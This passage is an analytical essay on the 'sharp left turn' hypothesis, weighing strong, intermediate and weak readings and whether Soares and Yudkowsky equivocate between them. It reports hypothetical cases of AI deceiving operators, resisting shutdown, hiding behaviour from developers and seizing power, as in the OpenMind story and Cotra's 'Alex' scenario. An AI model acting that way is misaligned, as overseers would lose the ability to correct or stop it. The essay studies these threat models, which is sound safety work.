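# Strong and weak readings of the sharp left turn, and the charge of equivocation

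## What the sharp left turn claim says, and what counts as equivocation

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how developing artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, named it in mid-2022. He predicted that AI systems will at some point become competent in situations far outside those covered in training, and that whatever had kept them working for their developers until then will not extend to these new situations.

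People have argued since about whether this is true and what it means. On a strong reading, once a system crosses some threshold of ability, alignment that had worked will almost certainly fail, and fail suddenly. On a weak reading, alignment tends to carry over less well than ability does. Some critics say that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, defend something like the weak claim and then draw conclusions that only the strong one could support.

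A system's *capabilities* are what it can do, regardless of its goals. Skill in chemistry, for example, is equally useful for making medicine and making poison.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. These two parts can differ, so a system might follow ordinary instructions well and still resist being switched off. Researchers call the second part *corrigibility*, a system's tendency to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down.

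*Generalization* is carrying a trained ability or disposition over to situations unlike those seen in training. A child who learns to add apples and then adds coins without further lessons has generalized. Developers can train on only a limited range of cases, so they rely on generalization for the rest. Abilities and dispositions do not necessarily generalize equally far.

### Soares's post and the OpenMind story

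Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* elaborates a line from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, June 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. The line, which ends the twenty-first item, is "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* listed the two posts together. Steven Byrnes's review of the later debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also describes Soares's post as an elaboration of something in Yudkowsky's.

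Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human intelligence, that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would probably need no special training for its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He has in mind the kind of generality that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He says the turn could also happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter, but his claim doesn't rely on that. In his scenario, the system's alignment turns out to have been shallow and fails to generalize "in the same stroke" as the leap in capabilities.

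To show how this would look to the people involved, Soares invents a team called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and have good luck getting them to pursue an objective described in English. As practice for shutdown, they train a system to let characters representing its operators remove it from a game. They train it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, to teach it to keep its side effects small. It learns to answer moral dilemmas as well as any other sort of question. The system passes all the tests, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

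Then the system takes the turn. The staff had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this habit of clear thinking works just as well in new domains. The shutdown training fails, and in Soares's telling the system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception is useful. This contrast is central to the post. Accurate thinking is useful nearly everywhere, so many kinds of training push a system towards it, whereas, according to Soares, nothing of similar strength pushes a system towards the particular goals its developers have in mind.

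The story also shows what Soares means when he says that alignment fails "by default". In his post, the phrase means "without technical solutions to the core alignment problems", even if people try to align the system. OpenMind's staff tried several methods, some of them clever, and the methods worked wherever they looked. Soares thinks almost nobody is looking for the solutions he has in mind, but he does not think they are out of reach. He calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and says that a good answer would either keep a system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards.

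Good test results before the turn would not reassure Soares, because he expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment and expects that improvement to build false confidence. He anticipates the objection that this makes his view unfalsifiable, and replies that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could watching systems pass certain levels of capability with no turn. He admits that he cannot say in advance which levels, though he hopes to recognize them when he sees them, so his reply gives skeptics very little to measure.

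### The comparison with evolution

Soares's central analogy is the history of our own species. Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on copies of their genes, through their own offspring and those of relatives. The apes knew nothing about genes. They had hunger and a sex drive, and in their surroundings those drives happened to produce surviving descendants, so an observer could have thought the apes were pursuing fitness itself.

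Later, humans became able to reason abstractly, and could in principle have eaten and had sex based on calculations about their genes. Instead, they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake. Their intelligence generalized to landing on the moon, but their apparent devotion to fitness did not generalize with it. In the analogy, natural selection stands for the training process, fitness for the objective that developers train towards, and the drives for the dispositions that a system actually picks up.

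Soares also uses the same history to support the word "sharp". Some people tell him that no single AI could take over the world, because a larger actor such as a state would already have a slightly weaker AI. He answers that the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in the ecosystem's record on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists a few replies (natural selection was not a clever designer, or the real advance was culture) but declines to argue further, saying he is "flatly summarizing" his point.

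The first use of the analogy seems stronger to me than the second, if only because Soares argues for it.

The condom example shows that a creature need not end up wanting what it was selected for, but one case cannot show how often that happens. One commenter under the post pointed out that humans are among the most successful species by the measure they supposedly abandoned. Another pointed out that a whole species outcompeted the other animals, whereas Soares predicts that a single system will outcompete everyone. Soares grants that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust their training.

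Yudkowsky's version in *AGI Ruin* also complicates the timing. He puts farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and says that people's behaviour stopped tracking reproductive fitness later still, in a burst of technology that included contraception. This is very fast by the standards of natural selection, but by human standards people had been generally intelligent for a long time before that change.

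### Equivocation and the motte-and-bailey

The strength of Soares's wording varies. His summary is that capabilities "generalize further than alignment", but elsewhere in the post he says that alignment predictably "falls apart". In a follow-up post, he writes that alignment "doesn't generalize similarly well" and that the turn "seems likely to break" many existing alignment properties. Generalizing less far is a milder outcome than falling apart. Whether this difference is a fault in his reasoning depends on what counts as equivocation.

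In the textbook definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives, an argument contains an equivocation when an ambiguous term occurs in it at least twice and has a different meaning the second time. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, has a short example:

1. Bats are mammals.
2. Bats have handles.
3. So, some mammals have handles.

The second line is false if "bats" means the animals, and the first line is false if it means the sporting equipment. The argument seems sound only to someone who reads each line in the sense that makes it true.

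That equivocation is easy to spot, but others are harder, and Stoneham argues that we can find them by asking for the speaker's reasons. Suppose someone says that equality is impossible because individuals differ, that socialism presupposes equality, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. "Equality" might mean that everyone ends up the same or that everyone deserves the same treatment. The speaker is equivocating if her reasons for one premise fit only one of these meanings and her reasons for the other premise fit only the other meaning. If she has reasons for both premises under the same meaning, she isn't equivocating, however poor those reasons are. Stoneham adds that a person can equivocate in a single assertion, by meaning it in one sense and giving reasons that support it only in another.

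An argument with the same flaw is easy to build from Soares's vocabulary. This one is invented:

1. Alignment generalizes less well than capabilities.
2. If alignment generalizes less well than capabilities, humans will lose control of a sufficiently capable AI.
3. So, humans will lose control of a sufficiently capable AI.

If "less well" means "somewhat less well", modest evidence is enough for the first premise, but the second is doubtful, because a system could be a little less aligned in new situations and still accept correction. If it means "hardly at all", the second premise is much easier to believe, but the first needs far more evidence. Someone who establishes the modest version of the first premise and goes straight to the conclusion is equivocating, but someone who has independent reasons for both premises on the same reading is not, even if those reasons later prove bad.

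A related charge is "motte-and-bailey", a term that Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took from a kind of medieval castle. People want to live in the bailey, which is pleasant land protected only by a ditch, but under attack they retreat to the motte, a dank stone tower. In an argument, the bailey is an exciting claim that someone wants to hold but can barely defend, and the motte is a dull claim that they can defend easily. They retreat to the dull claim under criticism and return to the exciting one once the critic leaves. Shackel speaks of "systematic vacillation", so a single retreat is not enough to justify the charge.

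The psychiatrist Scott Alexander helped to popularize the term "motte-and-bailey" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, where *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) made a fresh attempt to explain it. Shackel was impressed by how well people used it as a tool of analysis, but thought that some of them had mistaken what kind of thing it names. In a later note on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he insisted that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, a body of propositions, and so cannot be a fallacy, which is a bad argument. It also doesn't always involve equivocation, since a speaker can move between two claims without using any word in two senses. The doctrine does make fallacies easy to commit, and he describes the crudest as having the form "Motte, therefore Bailey".

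### When the charge holds

A charge of equivocation against Soares, Yudkowsky or one of their defenders needs four things to be true:

1. There are two distinct claims, so that one could be true and the other false.
2. The same person or text asserts both.
3. The defence offered supports only the weaker claim.
4. The conclusion needs the stronger claim.

The last two matter most, and they follow from Stoneham's point about reasons. Ambiguity alone does not make an argument faulty. A biology teacher might say that bats are mammals and that bats fly, so some mammals fly. The word "bat" is ambiguous, but the argument is fine because there is good reason to believe both premises about the animals. Similarly, an author could state the sharp left turn strongly on one page and weakly on the next without any fault in the argument, as long as the conclusion follows from the weak version or the strong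 version has its own support.

Openly weakening a claim is not equivocation. Someone who said collapse was certain, and after hearing a good objection says only that it is likely, has publicly changed their mind. But their conclusion has to change too. If they forecast catastrophe as confidently as before, with nothing new to support it, they are still relying on the claim they gave up.

It is also not equivocation for two people to hold different versions of the claim. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that fast capability gains "may break" many of the conditions that alignment depends on, and Soares writes that alignment will "predictably" fail to generalize. The first claim is cautious and the second is bold, but comparing them proves nothing about either man's reasoning. A critic who attributes the bold claim to someone who holds only the cautious one has built a straw man, a distorted version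 of that person's view that is easier to refute.

Shackel, in his note on the Practical Ethics blog, allows criticism of several people at once if they profess the same doctrine and some defend the motte while others advance the bailey. Soares and Yudkowsky are close enough in outlook for a critic to try this. But the charge is against a shared doctrine, so the critic would first have to show that both men hold it in the same form.

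Vagueness is a different fault from equivocation. No exact number of stones makes a heap, but a person who calls a pile of stones a heap is making only one claim about it. Soares says that alignment will fail once capabilities start to generalize "real well", but he does not say how well that is, which makes his prediction hard to check. The vagueness would become equivocation only if he, or someone arguing on his behalf, gave the phrase one meaning to defend the premise and another to reach the conclusion.

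## The separate claims inside the thesis

The words "strong" and "weak" suggest a single scale, with a cautious version of the sharp left turn at one end and a bold version at the other. But people can disagree about at least five things:

- how fast capabilities change
- how many domains change together
- how badly alignment fails (a lag, a partial failure or a collapse)
- how probable the failure is
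- whether anyone can repair it

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could expect alignment to fail overnight and the developers to return to an older version of the system the next morning. Someone else could expect alignment to erode over ten years and never recover.

### Krakovna's breakdown

In August 2022, two months after Soares's post, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and several colleagues split the thesis into three main claims. They added two optional claims that make the scenario more dangerous.

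- **Claim 1:** Capabilities generalize far. A system performs well in many domains that its training did not target, with no tuning for each domain.
- **Claim 1a (optional):** Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** Capabilities generalize in a discrete phase transition, the way water freezes at a particular temperature, and not continuously.
- **Claim 2:** Alignment techniques that worked before stop working during this transition.
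- **Claim 3:** Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

Far generalization comes first because nobody is going to train a system to disempower humanity, so a system could do that only with abilities it had learned for other purposes. Krakovna and her colleagues think abilities could generalize this far if much of the system's learning takes place outside training, just as human culture changes outside genetic evolution and much faster. For instance, a system might write notes to itself and build on them. Abilities might also generalize this far if training happens to produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of separate tricks.

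Whether capabilities generalize "far" depends on what counts as a new domain and what counts as performing well in it. One commenter doubted that even human capabilities generalize far. People who learn to crawl on hardwood floors can also crawl on carpet, but people who learn to hunt fly larvae need more training before they can hunt big game.

Whether capabilities generalize all at once (Claim 1a) affects what developers can do about the turn. In a follow-up, Krakovna and her colleagues considered a plan to find a system with good goals before the turn and rely on it to protect those goals. The system would need to be able to think about its own goals early on, so the plan fails if that ability arrives only with all the others. They thought it would probably come sooner, because people who aren't good planners in general can still foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers.

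The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related doubt about Soares's post, suggesting that a system might become excellent at science before it becomes good at pursuing its own goals. *Threat Model Literature Review*, the DeepMind safety team's survey of accounts of AI catastrophe, lists this possibility that people might get a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent among the weaknesses of Soares's account.

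The phase transition (Claim 1b) could happen even if the underlying skills improve steadily. A system might get a little better at many things each month but lack one skill it needs to make good use of them. Once it gained that skill, its other skills would become much more effective. One candidate is situational awareness, an understanding of its place in the world and of how its training and deployment work.

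The word "discontinuity" is also used in more than one sense. In a comment under *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, says she usually uses it to mean that one system does much better than the system before it, rather than a jump during a single system's training. She doubts that a jump during training matters unless the finished system is also discontinuously better than its predecessor.

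A smooth rise in capabilities need not be slow, either, and could be over in months. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to using "slow" for a scenario that might arrive sooner than the "fast" one, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Claim 3, that humans cannot intervene, can come true in two ways. People might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice and still fail to make progress on alignment in time. Only the first way involves speed, and inattention alone would be enough to bring it about.

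One commenter asked Soares how much of his pessimism depended on a sharp turn. If capabilities grew gradually, the commenter reasoned, developers could correct each failure as it appeared and keep training the system to be corrigible as it improved. But the commenter also saw two ways this could fail. Past some level of capability, humans can no longer tell whether a system's outputs are aligned, so they cannot correct it. And a reckless competitor could raise capabilities quickly while everyone else was being careful.

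### A shared threat model without the sharp turn

A threat model is an account of how some harm would come about. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, members of DeepMind's safety team looked for one they all found plausible. They supposed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how it had most likely happened, so their answer does not estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

One threat model assumes that developers reach AGI by scaling up current methods, without many more fundamental innovations. They train a large model on broad data and then refine it using human feedback. Part of the risk comes from *specification gaming*, in which training sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour. Slightly more comes from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal its developers intended does not.

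The resulting system compares plans by their outcomes and picks the best by a standard that nobody meant to give it. It seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal, and it hides what it is doing, so its developers don't catch it. Tools for looking inside AI systems turn out to be hard to build, and important people don't respond adequately to warning signs.

The team considered Ajeya Cotra's account the closest to its own. As *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes it, a company trains a model called Alex to be competent and, as far as human evaluators can tell, safe. Alex learns that it is a model in training and behaves well because good behaviour earns reward. The company later runs many copies of Alex to automate scientific research, and human control weakens. By then Alex no longer gains anything by behaving well, and it tries to take power. This story doesn't require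 Alex to become highly capable suddenly, or in every subject at once.

Krakovna later compared the shared model with her own breakdown of the sharp left turn. She found that the shared model includes the claims that capabilities generalize far (Claim 1) and that humans fail to intervene (Claim 3). It omits the requirements that capabilities generalize all at once (Claim 1a) or in a sudden transition (Claim 1b).

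Claim 2, that alignment techniques fail, was less clear-cut. Krakovna thought the shared model probably requires a weaker version, in which techniques fail in some way to apply to more powerful systems. For example, interpretability tools might miss deceptive reasoning. As she understands it, the sharp left turn requires the techniques to be fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems, and she expected that in most such cases they would not be.

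Her "weaker version" is still much more alarming than the weak reading of the whole thesis. On the weak reading, alignment could carry over slightly less well than capabilities while developers still catch every serious problem, but in her version they miss at least one important problem.

The shared model is close to the intermediate reading. In both, the change can be gradual and humans fail to stop it. But the shared model describes a route to catastrophe and doesn't include the claim that this route is the default. Krakovna has continued to endorse the model but remains uncertain how likely its deceptive part is to arise in large language models.

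### How badly and how probably alignment fails

The claim that alignment techniques "stop working" leaves open how much goes wrong. Soares distinguishes between directing a capable system towards a chosen objective and keeping it corrigible and low-impact. He illustrates both with Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes enormous capability. If the system makes strawberries and not something else, its developers have directed it successfully. If it then stops, it is corrigible, or at least understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

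A system might complete the strawberry task and then refuse to stop. Alignment could also fail partially in other ways. One commenter guessed that corrigibility generalizes very badly, ordinary values generalize tolerably, and the principles people use to weigh those values against each other generalize very well. If the commenter is right, a powerful system might resist correction and still treat people decently. Whether developers should count that as a catastrophe is a hard question that the claim "alignment fails to generalize" leaves open.

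Soares's readers also disagree about what breaks. A defender's review, *Sharp Left Turn*, complains that people mistake the thesis for the simple observation that capabilities generalize more than alignment, and miss the specific dynamics behind it. In the full text, also posted in the comments on Soares's post, the reviewer imagines a neural network that starts as a loose collection of rules of thumb, which together roughly serve some goals. Training favours whatever improves performance, so a more coherent and goal-directed part of the network may come to dominate. Nothing in training ensures that this part shares the goals of the original collection.

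A commenter on Krakovna's follow-up described a different failure, in which the system keeps its old goals. Those goals were never quite what people wanted, but a weak system could not act on them well enough for the difference to show. This version fits Soares's remark that alignment is "revealed to be shallow", since "revealed" implies that the flaw was already there. It also means that the strong reading's "alignment that had worked" may have worked only in the sense that the system behaved well in the situations people had tried.

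Statements about probability need similar care because they involve at least two probabilities, the chance that capabilities will generalize far and the chance that alignment will fail if they do. Suppose someone puts the first at 20% and the second at 95%. They think alignment will almost certainly fail at the turn, as the strong reading requires, but give the whole sequence only a 19% chance.

Soares predicts that capabilities will generalize very well, and he sees "a very large chance" that AGI will kill everyone. He rejects the argument that people should work on the problem even if that chance is tiny. He would call an AGI "safe" if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which suggests how bad he thinks the starting position is. But he attributes most of his pessimism to neglect of the problem, not to its technical difficulty.

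### Soares's wording, phrase by phrase

Soares writes that alignment proves shallow "in the same stroke" as capabilities "leap forward". The phrase "leap forward" supports the strong reading, because a leap is quick. "In the same stroke" is less decisive, since it could mean only that the two changes happen together. For example, if capabilities took five years to generalize, alignment could fail over the same five years.

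Readers have tended to interpret the thesis as a stronger claim. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes it as saying that "all the alignment techniques" stop working at the same time as capabilities advance, and for essentially the same reason. Soares does say that the system's alignment will fail to generalize. But when he explains why, he says that the gain in capabilities is "liable to break a bunch of your existing alignment properties", which allows that some of them might survive, or that none might break.

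Soares thinks that once capabilities generalize in the way he describes, alignment will "predictably" fail to generalize with them. This supports the strong reading on probability but not the strong reading on speed, because slow changes can be predictable too.

Soares's boldest sentence comes from the OpenMind story. After the turn, he writes, "the capabilities quickly improve outside of its training distribution, while the alignment falls apart". He describes a fast change and a severe failure, and says that they happen predictably. This is the best evidence in the post for the strong reading. The story is invented, but Soares clearly means it to show what he expects.

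The phrase **"by default"** makes the failure conditional, since Soares uses it to mean "without technical solutions". This supports the intermediate reading, on which present methods fail but better ones might work. He also sets no deadline, writing only that attempts to keep an AGI low-impact and willing to shut down will "ultimately" get steamrolled.

In footnote 4, Soares sets recursive self-improvement aside. This removes one common reason to expect the sudden change in the strong reading, but it leaves the speed of the turn open. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* points out that an AI could improve itself recursively and still improve continuously. A system that never redesigned itself could also make a sudden jump, for instance by acquiring the one skill whose absence had been holding it back.

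The comparison of humans with chimpanzees in the same footnote does suggest a threshold, which is part of the strong reading. But it doesn't show how long a system takes to cross that threshold.

**"Capabilities generalize further than alignment."** On its own, this sentence from Soares's closing summary supports only the weak reading. It would be true even if alignment held in 95% of the situations in which a system was competent.

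The next sentence is much stronger. Soares says that this difference, by default, "ruins your ability to direct the AGI" and breaks the constraints that were supposed to keep it corrigible. A slight difference would not obviously do that, so either he means a large one or he needs a reason why a small one is enough. Either way, in the full summary Soares describes a severe failure without saying how quickly it happens, which fits the intermediate reading better than the weak one.

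The summary is less pessimistic than the intermediate reading about realigning a system after the turn, since Soares counts this as one possible solution. It would be very difficult in practice if the system behaved like OpenMind's, because the system would resist.

He also hints at timing. He writes that people seem likely to kill themselves by accident "within a few years" of having AGIs unless someone performs a "pivotal act", meaning a decisive step that ends the danger. A few years is longer than the word "stroke" suggests, though a sudden turn could still come at any point during that time.

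The post therefore supports the strong reading best on probability. It mostly supports that reading on severity too, but it supports both readings on speed. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, has a short *Sharp Left Turn* entry that is more cautious. It describes capabilities that generalize across many domains while alignment properties that held earlier fail to generalize. It mentions neither suddenness nor near-certainty, so someone who learned the term there could accept the idea of a sharp left turn without accepting the strong reading.

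### The three readings compared

The strong reading includes no claim about repair, because a sudden failure is not necessarily permanent. In the table's intermediate column, "by default" means that researchers have not found alignment methods better than the present ones.

| | Strong reading | Intermediate reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast capabilities change** | Suddenly, at some threshold | Possibly over years | At any speed |
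| **How many domains change together** | Many, at about the same time | Many in the end, not necessarily together | Any number |
| **How badly alignment fails** | It collapses | Present methods fail, and humans lose the ability to correct the system | It lags behind capabilities, perhaps only somewhat |
| **How probable the failure is** | Almost certain once a system reaches the threshold | Expected by default | A tendency, with exceptions |
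| **Whether anyone can repair it** | Left open, though there is little time | Not after the change | Left open, and often possible |

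## The strong reading: sudden and predictable collapse

Human history may show that an intelligent species can come to pursue things other than what natural selection favored, but it doesn't explain why the same should happen to machines, let alone suddenly and almost every time. Soares and Yudkowsky base their explanation on the view that there are few ways to think well but endlessly many things to want.

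Proponents of the strong reading would need to show that alignment fails as capabilities generalize, that it fails suddenly, and that it almost always fails. Most steps in their argument support only one of these claims.

### The attractor well

Soares writes that good capabilities "form something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Here, that state is accurate, useful thinking. Learning to repair engines and learning to run a restaurant take different practice, but people do better at both if they notice their mistakes and test their guesses. Soares expects many kinds of training to teach an AI the same general lessons, which should then work on problems outside its training.

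He thinks these lessons have a simple underlying logical structure, much as arithmetic does. Anyone who knows how to divide can divide apples, coins or rocket fuel. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same claim in point 22 of *AGI Ruin*, where he says that a relatively simple core explains why complicated minds work, and that alignment has no such core.

In a Twitter post that a commenter copied under Soares's post, Ronny Fernandez made a similar point using description length, the amount of information needed to specify something. Fernandez argued that ideal agency has a short description, while corrigibility and human values do not. On this view, general intelligence is a wide target for training, and a general intelligence that people would be glad to have built is a small target inside it.

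The well would also explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding or foresight, since it only had to reach the slope by chance. Soares doesn't think a system has to slide very far, either, since humans outdo chimps at an enormous range of skills while still being far from perfect reasoners.

If the well exists, it is a good reason to expect capabilities to generalize far, but a much weaker reason to expect them to do so suddenly. A marble can roll slowly down a gentle slope, and Soares doesn't say how steep the well is.

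One commenter doubted that the well exists. They had looked for firm foundations in probability theory, the scientific method and consequentialism, and each time found problems but no solid replacement. But people reached the Moon without settling the foundations of probability, so the lessons of good thinking can be very useful even if nobody can give them a final form.

### The free parameter

Soares adds that the well has "a free parameter", the system's goal, which good thinking doesn't determine. Similarly, a campaign manager's skill at winning elections doesn't determine which party they work for. According to Soares, no comparably strong well pulls a system towards the objectives its developers prefer.

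In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky makes a parallel argument about what corrects mistakes: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." If a system believes that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes when it can carry only 20, one of its predictions will eventually fail, and training can then correct both the belief and the bad habit of inference behind it.

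Suppose developers want a system to help its users, but it learns to seek the users' approval instead. If users approve of help throughout training, both goals produce the same behaviour, so training has no error to correct. The difference appears only in a new situation, perhaps one where flattery earns more approval than help. Yudkowsky adds that many different goals are stable, meaning that a system that reflected on any of them would keep it.

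A more capable system would presumably understand people better, and one commenter thought this would pull it towards what people really value. Soares answers that understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to expect that enhanced chimps who understood genetic fitness would give up their hunger drives sooner than enhanced squirrels would.

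Another commenter, defending Soares, conceded that there is some pull towards human values but said that the area it covers is tiny. The defender compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and alignment with human values to a teacup. Something that rolls quickly into the canyon while carrying a teacup will probably break it. Corrigibility is an empty swimming pool on top of a mountain, which is easier to hit than the teacup but full of explosives that go off as the system descends into the canyon. These metaphors make the claim vivid, but they don't provide any way to measure how small the area of pull towards human values is.

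Someone else suggested that "do what is best for all" might be a well of its own, because any agent that deals with others learns the difference between cooperation and conflict. The defender replied that the phrase sounds simple only because the English words are short. "Best" and "all" can each mean a huge number of things, and a goal that could run inside a program would need one specific meaning for each. This is a good reply to the claim that the goal is simple, but it doesn't rule out a general pull towards cooperation.

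Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because developers can penalize bad goals even if the physical world doesn't. They can penalize flattery when they see it and design training to expose hidden differences. One commenter proposed training a system on scenarios in which it becomes much smarter and has to stay aligned, which would create the missing well, but conceded that such a training set is not easy to make. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies only to differences that developers fail to notice or can't test for. There may be many of those, particularly in systems that understand more than their developers do, but he can't establish how many from the nature of goals alone.

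The free parameter also doesn't explain why a good goal would go bad. A marble on a flat table has nothing pulling it towards the centre, but it stays there if someone puts it there. Likewise, if developers had given a system roughly the right goal, the lack of a pull towards that goal would be no reason to expect the goal to change. The free parameter helps the strong reading mostly by making an acceptable goal seem unlikely, if many goals fit the training and only a few are acceptable. But this argument treats training as a random draw from all the goals that fit, when developers choose their training to favour some goals over others.

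### Wearing away the restraints

Soares has a reason to expect active damage, because capable systems have instrumental incentives, or reasons to want something as a means to something else. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can do very little for that goal once it is off. In point 23 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that corrigibility runs counter to goal-directed reasoning for this reason, since a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to cause the shutdown.

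Developers might train a weak system to stop whenever an operator presses a button. The system stops out of habit, without understanding how stopping affects its task. A more capable version has the same habit, but it can also work out that it will finish its task only if the button doesn't work. Soares expects this reasoning to eventually override the habit. He compares such habits to errors in arithmetic, which people abandon once they learn to add properly.

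The comparison with arithmetic assumes that the system's goals conflict with accepting shutdown. A wrong sum conflicts with arithmetic itself, so anyone who gets better at arithmetic has a reason to drop it. But a system that really wanted its operators to stay in charge would have a reason to protect the shutdown button, and greater intelligence would make it better at doing so. One of Soares's commenters argued along these lines that corrigibility could be an attractor, since operators could use a corrigible system to make it more corrigible still. Soares would presumably reply that training instils the habit of accepting shutdown and not the deeper goal of keeping operators in charge. He may be right, but then this step of the argument depends on the free parameter.

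He has another reason, from a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. As Byrnes summarizes it, a system that makes discoveries on its own has to think about its own thinking, and this leads it to reconsider its goals. People sometimes do this, and their goals can change a lot as a result. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts the argument. He calls the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", and would want to know more about how developers had built and trained the system.

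Of all the steps, this one gives the strongest reason to expect failure, though mainly failure of shutdown and correction. A system could resist both and still have decent aims. The step gives little evidence about speed, because incentives might weaken the system's habit of complying over years, and the developers might see it hesitate before it refused.

Yudkowsky's argument that the collapse would be sudden relies on point 15 of *AGI Ruin*. He thinks fast capability gains are likely, and that if they come, many of the conditions that alignment depends on could break at about the same time. Point 23 helps explain why. It may take a very intelligent system to find some of the arguments against accepting correction, so developers would not encounter those arguments one at a time in weaker systems. If a system gained that intelligence within a few weeks, it might find most of them in the same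 few weeks. The suddenness comes entirely from the fast gain, and with slow gains the same reasoning would lead to a series of separate failures.

### How a more coherent agent could take over

The review *Sharp Left Turn* describes a more coherent part of a neural network taking over from a jumble of rules of thumb. Training itself could produce a sudden change in this way. A network learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers, each following the gradient, the direction that most improves its score.

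Suppose a network that controls a delivery robot has learned rules such as slowing down near children and returning to the depot on request, and the company is happy with it. Part of the network then begins to plan. It predicts the results of different routes and picks the one that leads to the most deliveries. The planner scores better than the rules, so each adjustment gives it a little more control over the robot.

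The company's wishes were spread across the old rules, and the planner stores its goal in a different place and form. An adjustment that strengthens the planner doesn't copy those wishes into it. As the reviewer puts it, the gradient points towards a more general and coherent agent, but not towards one with the same goals as the jumble it replaces. The planner may still return to the depot throughout training, since returning improves its score. Later, when nobody is scoring its deliveries, it may have no reason to return.

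The reviewer describes two ways this could happen. Parts of the network that are slightly better at planning might grow and displace the others, so that the whole network gradually comes to resemble them. Or the network might change abruptly, similar to *grokking*, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has mastered its training examples.

Unlike the attractor well, the switch would let the strong reading explain why the failure is sudden without any speed-up in AI research as a whole, and how alignment that really worked, rather than alignment that was always shallow, could disappear. The company would have been right that the jumble of rules was aligned, but wrong to think the same of the planner that replaced it.

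But the mechanism shows only that failure is possible. A gradient that doesn't favour the old goals doesn't oppose them either. If the company keeps penalizing robots that ignore requests to return, those penalties also shape the planner, at least wherever the company is watching. The reviewer writes only that the new goals "could be quite different", not that they almost certainly will be. The reviewer also admits that they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well, and offers no experiment in which a network replaced one set of goals with another in this way.

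The reviewer accuses readers of missing these dynamics when they take from Soares's post only that capabilities generalize more than alignment. Even the Alignment Forum's entry, also called *Sharp Left Turn*, describes the outcome without giving a cause. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If researchers found that refusal training carries over to new languages less well than fluency does, they would confirm that capabilities generalize more than alignment, but they would learn nothing about whether a planner can take over a network and bring its own goals with it.

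However, the complaint is a little harsh on the readers. Soares writes about the well, the free parameter and the incentives, but the reviewer added the idea of competition between parts of a network. The reviewer concedes that Soares's post might not be well written for a general audience.

### Ngo's question about timing

Richard Ngo accepted, for the sake of argument, that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals each have a logical structure. Accurate thinking includes solving scientific problems, and the pursuit of goals includes avoiding shutdown. He asked Soares why a system wouldn't learn something close to the first structure well before the second. Ngo's impression was that Yudkowsky considers the two structures basically the same.

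Ngo used an example from physics to show why this might not be enough. Suppose someone before the industrial revolution had argued that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, that people would soon control superhuman amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create superhuman amounts of matter. The premise about matter and energy is true, but the conclusion is false because making even a person-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than humans can generate. Science and goal-directedness might be linked in the same way, so that even a large gain in scientific ability would bring very little goal-directedness.

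No commenter on the post answers Ngo directly. The reviewer comes closest, claiming that being better at achieving goals improves a network's performance, so training should favour the two together. Byrnes's summary of Soares's views on self-reflection contains another possible answer. If a system has to examine its own thinking to make discoveries, great scientific skill can't develop long before the habit of questioning its own motives.

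Both answers give reasons to expect a link between capability and coherent goals, which Ngo had already granted might exist. He asked how much coherence comes with a given gain in capability, and neither answer addresses that. A system might become a superb chemist while its goals are still incoherent. Its developers would then have time to use and study it, and perhaps to have it work on alignment. Coherent goals might still develop later and cause the same trouble, so Ngo's question weakens the claim that alignment fails "in the same stroke" more than the claim that it fails at all.

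### Whether the human jump had special causes

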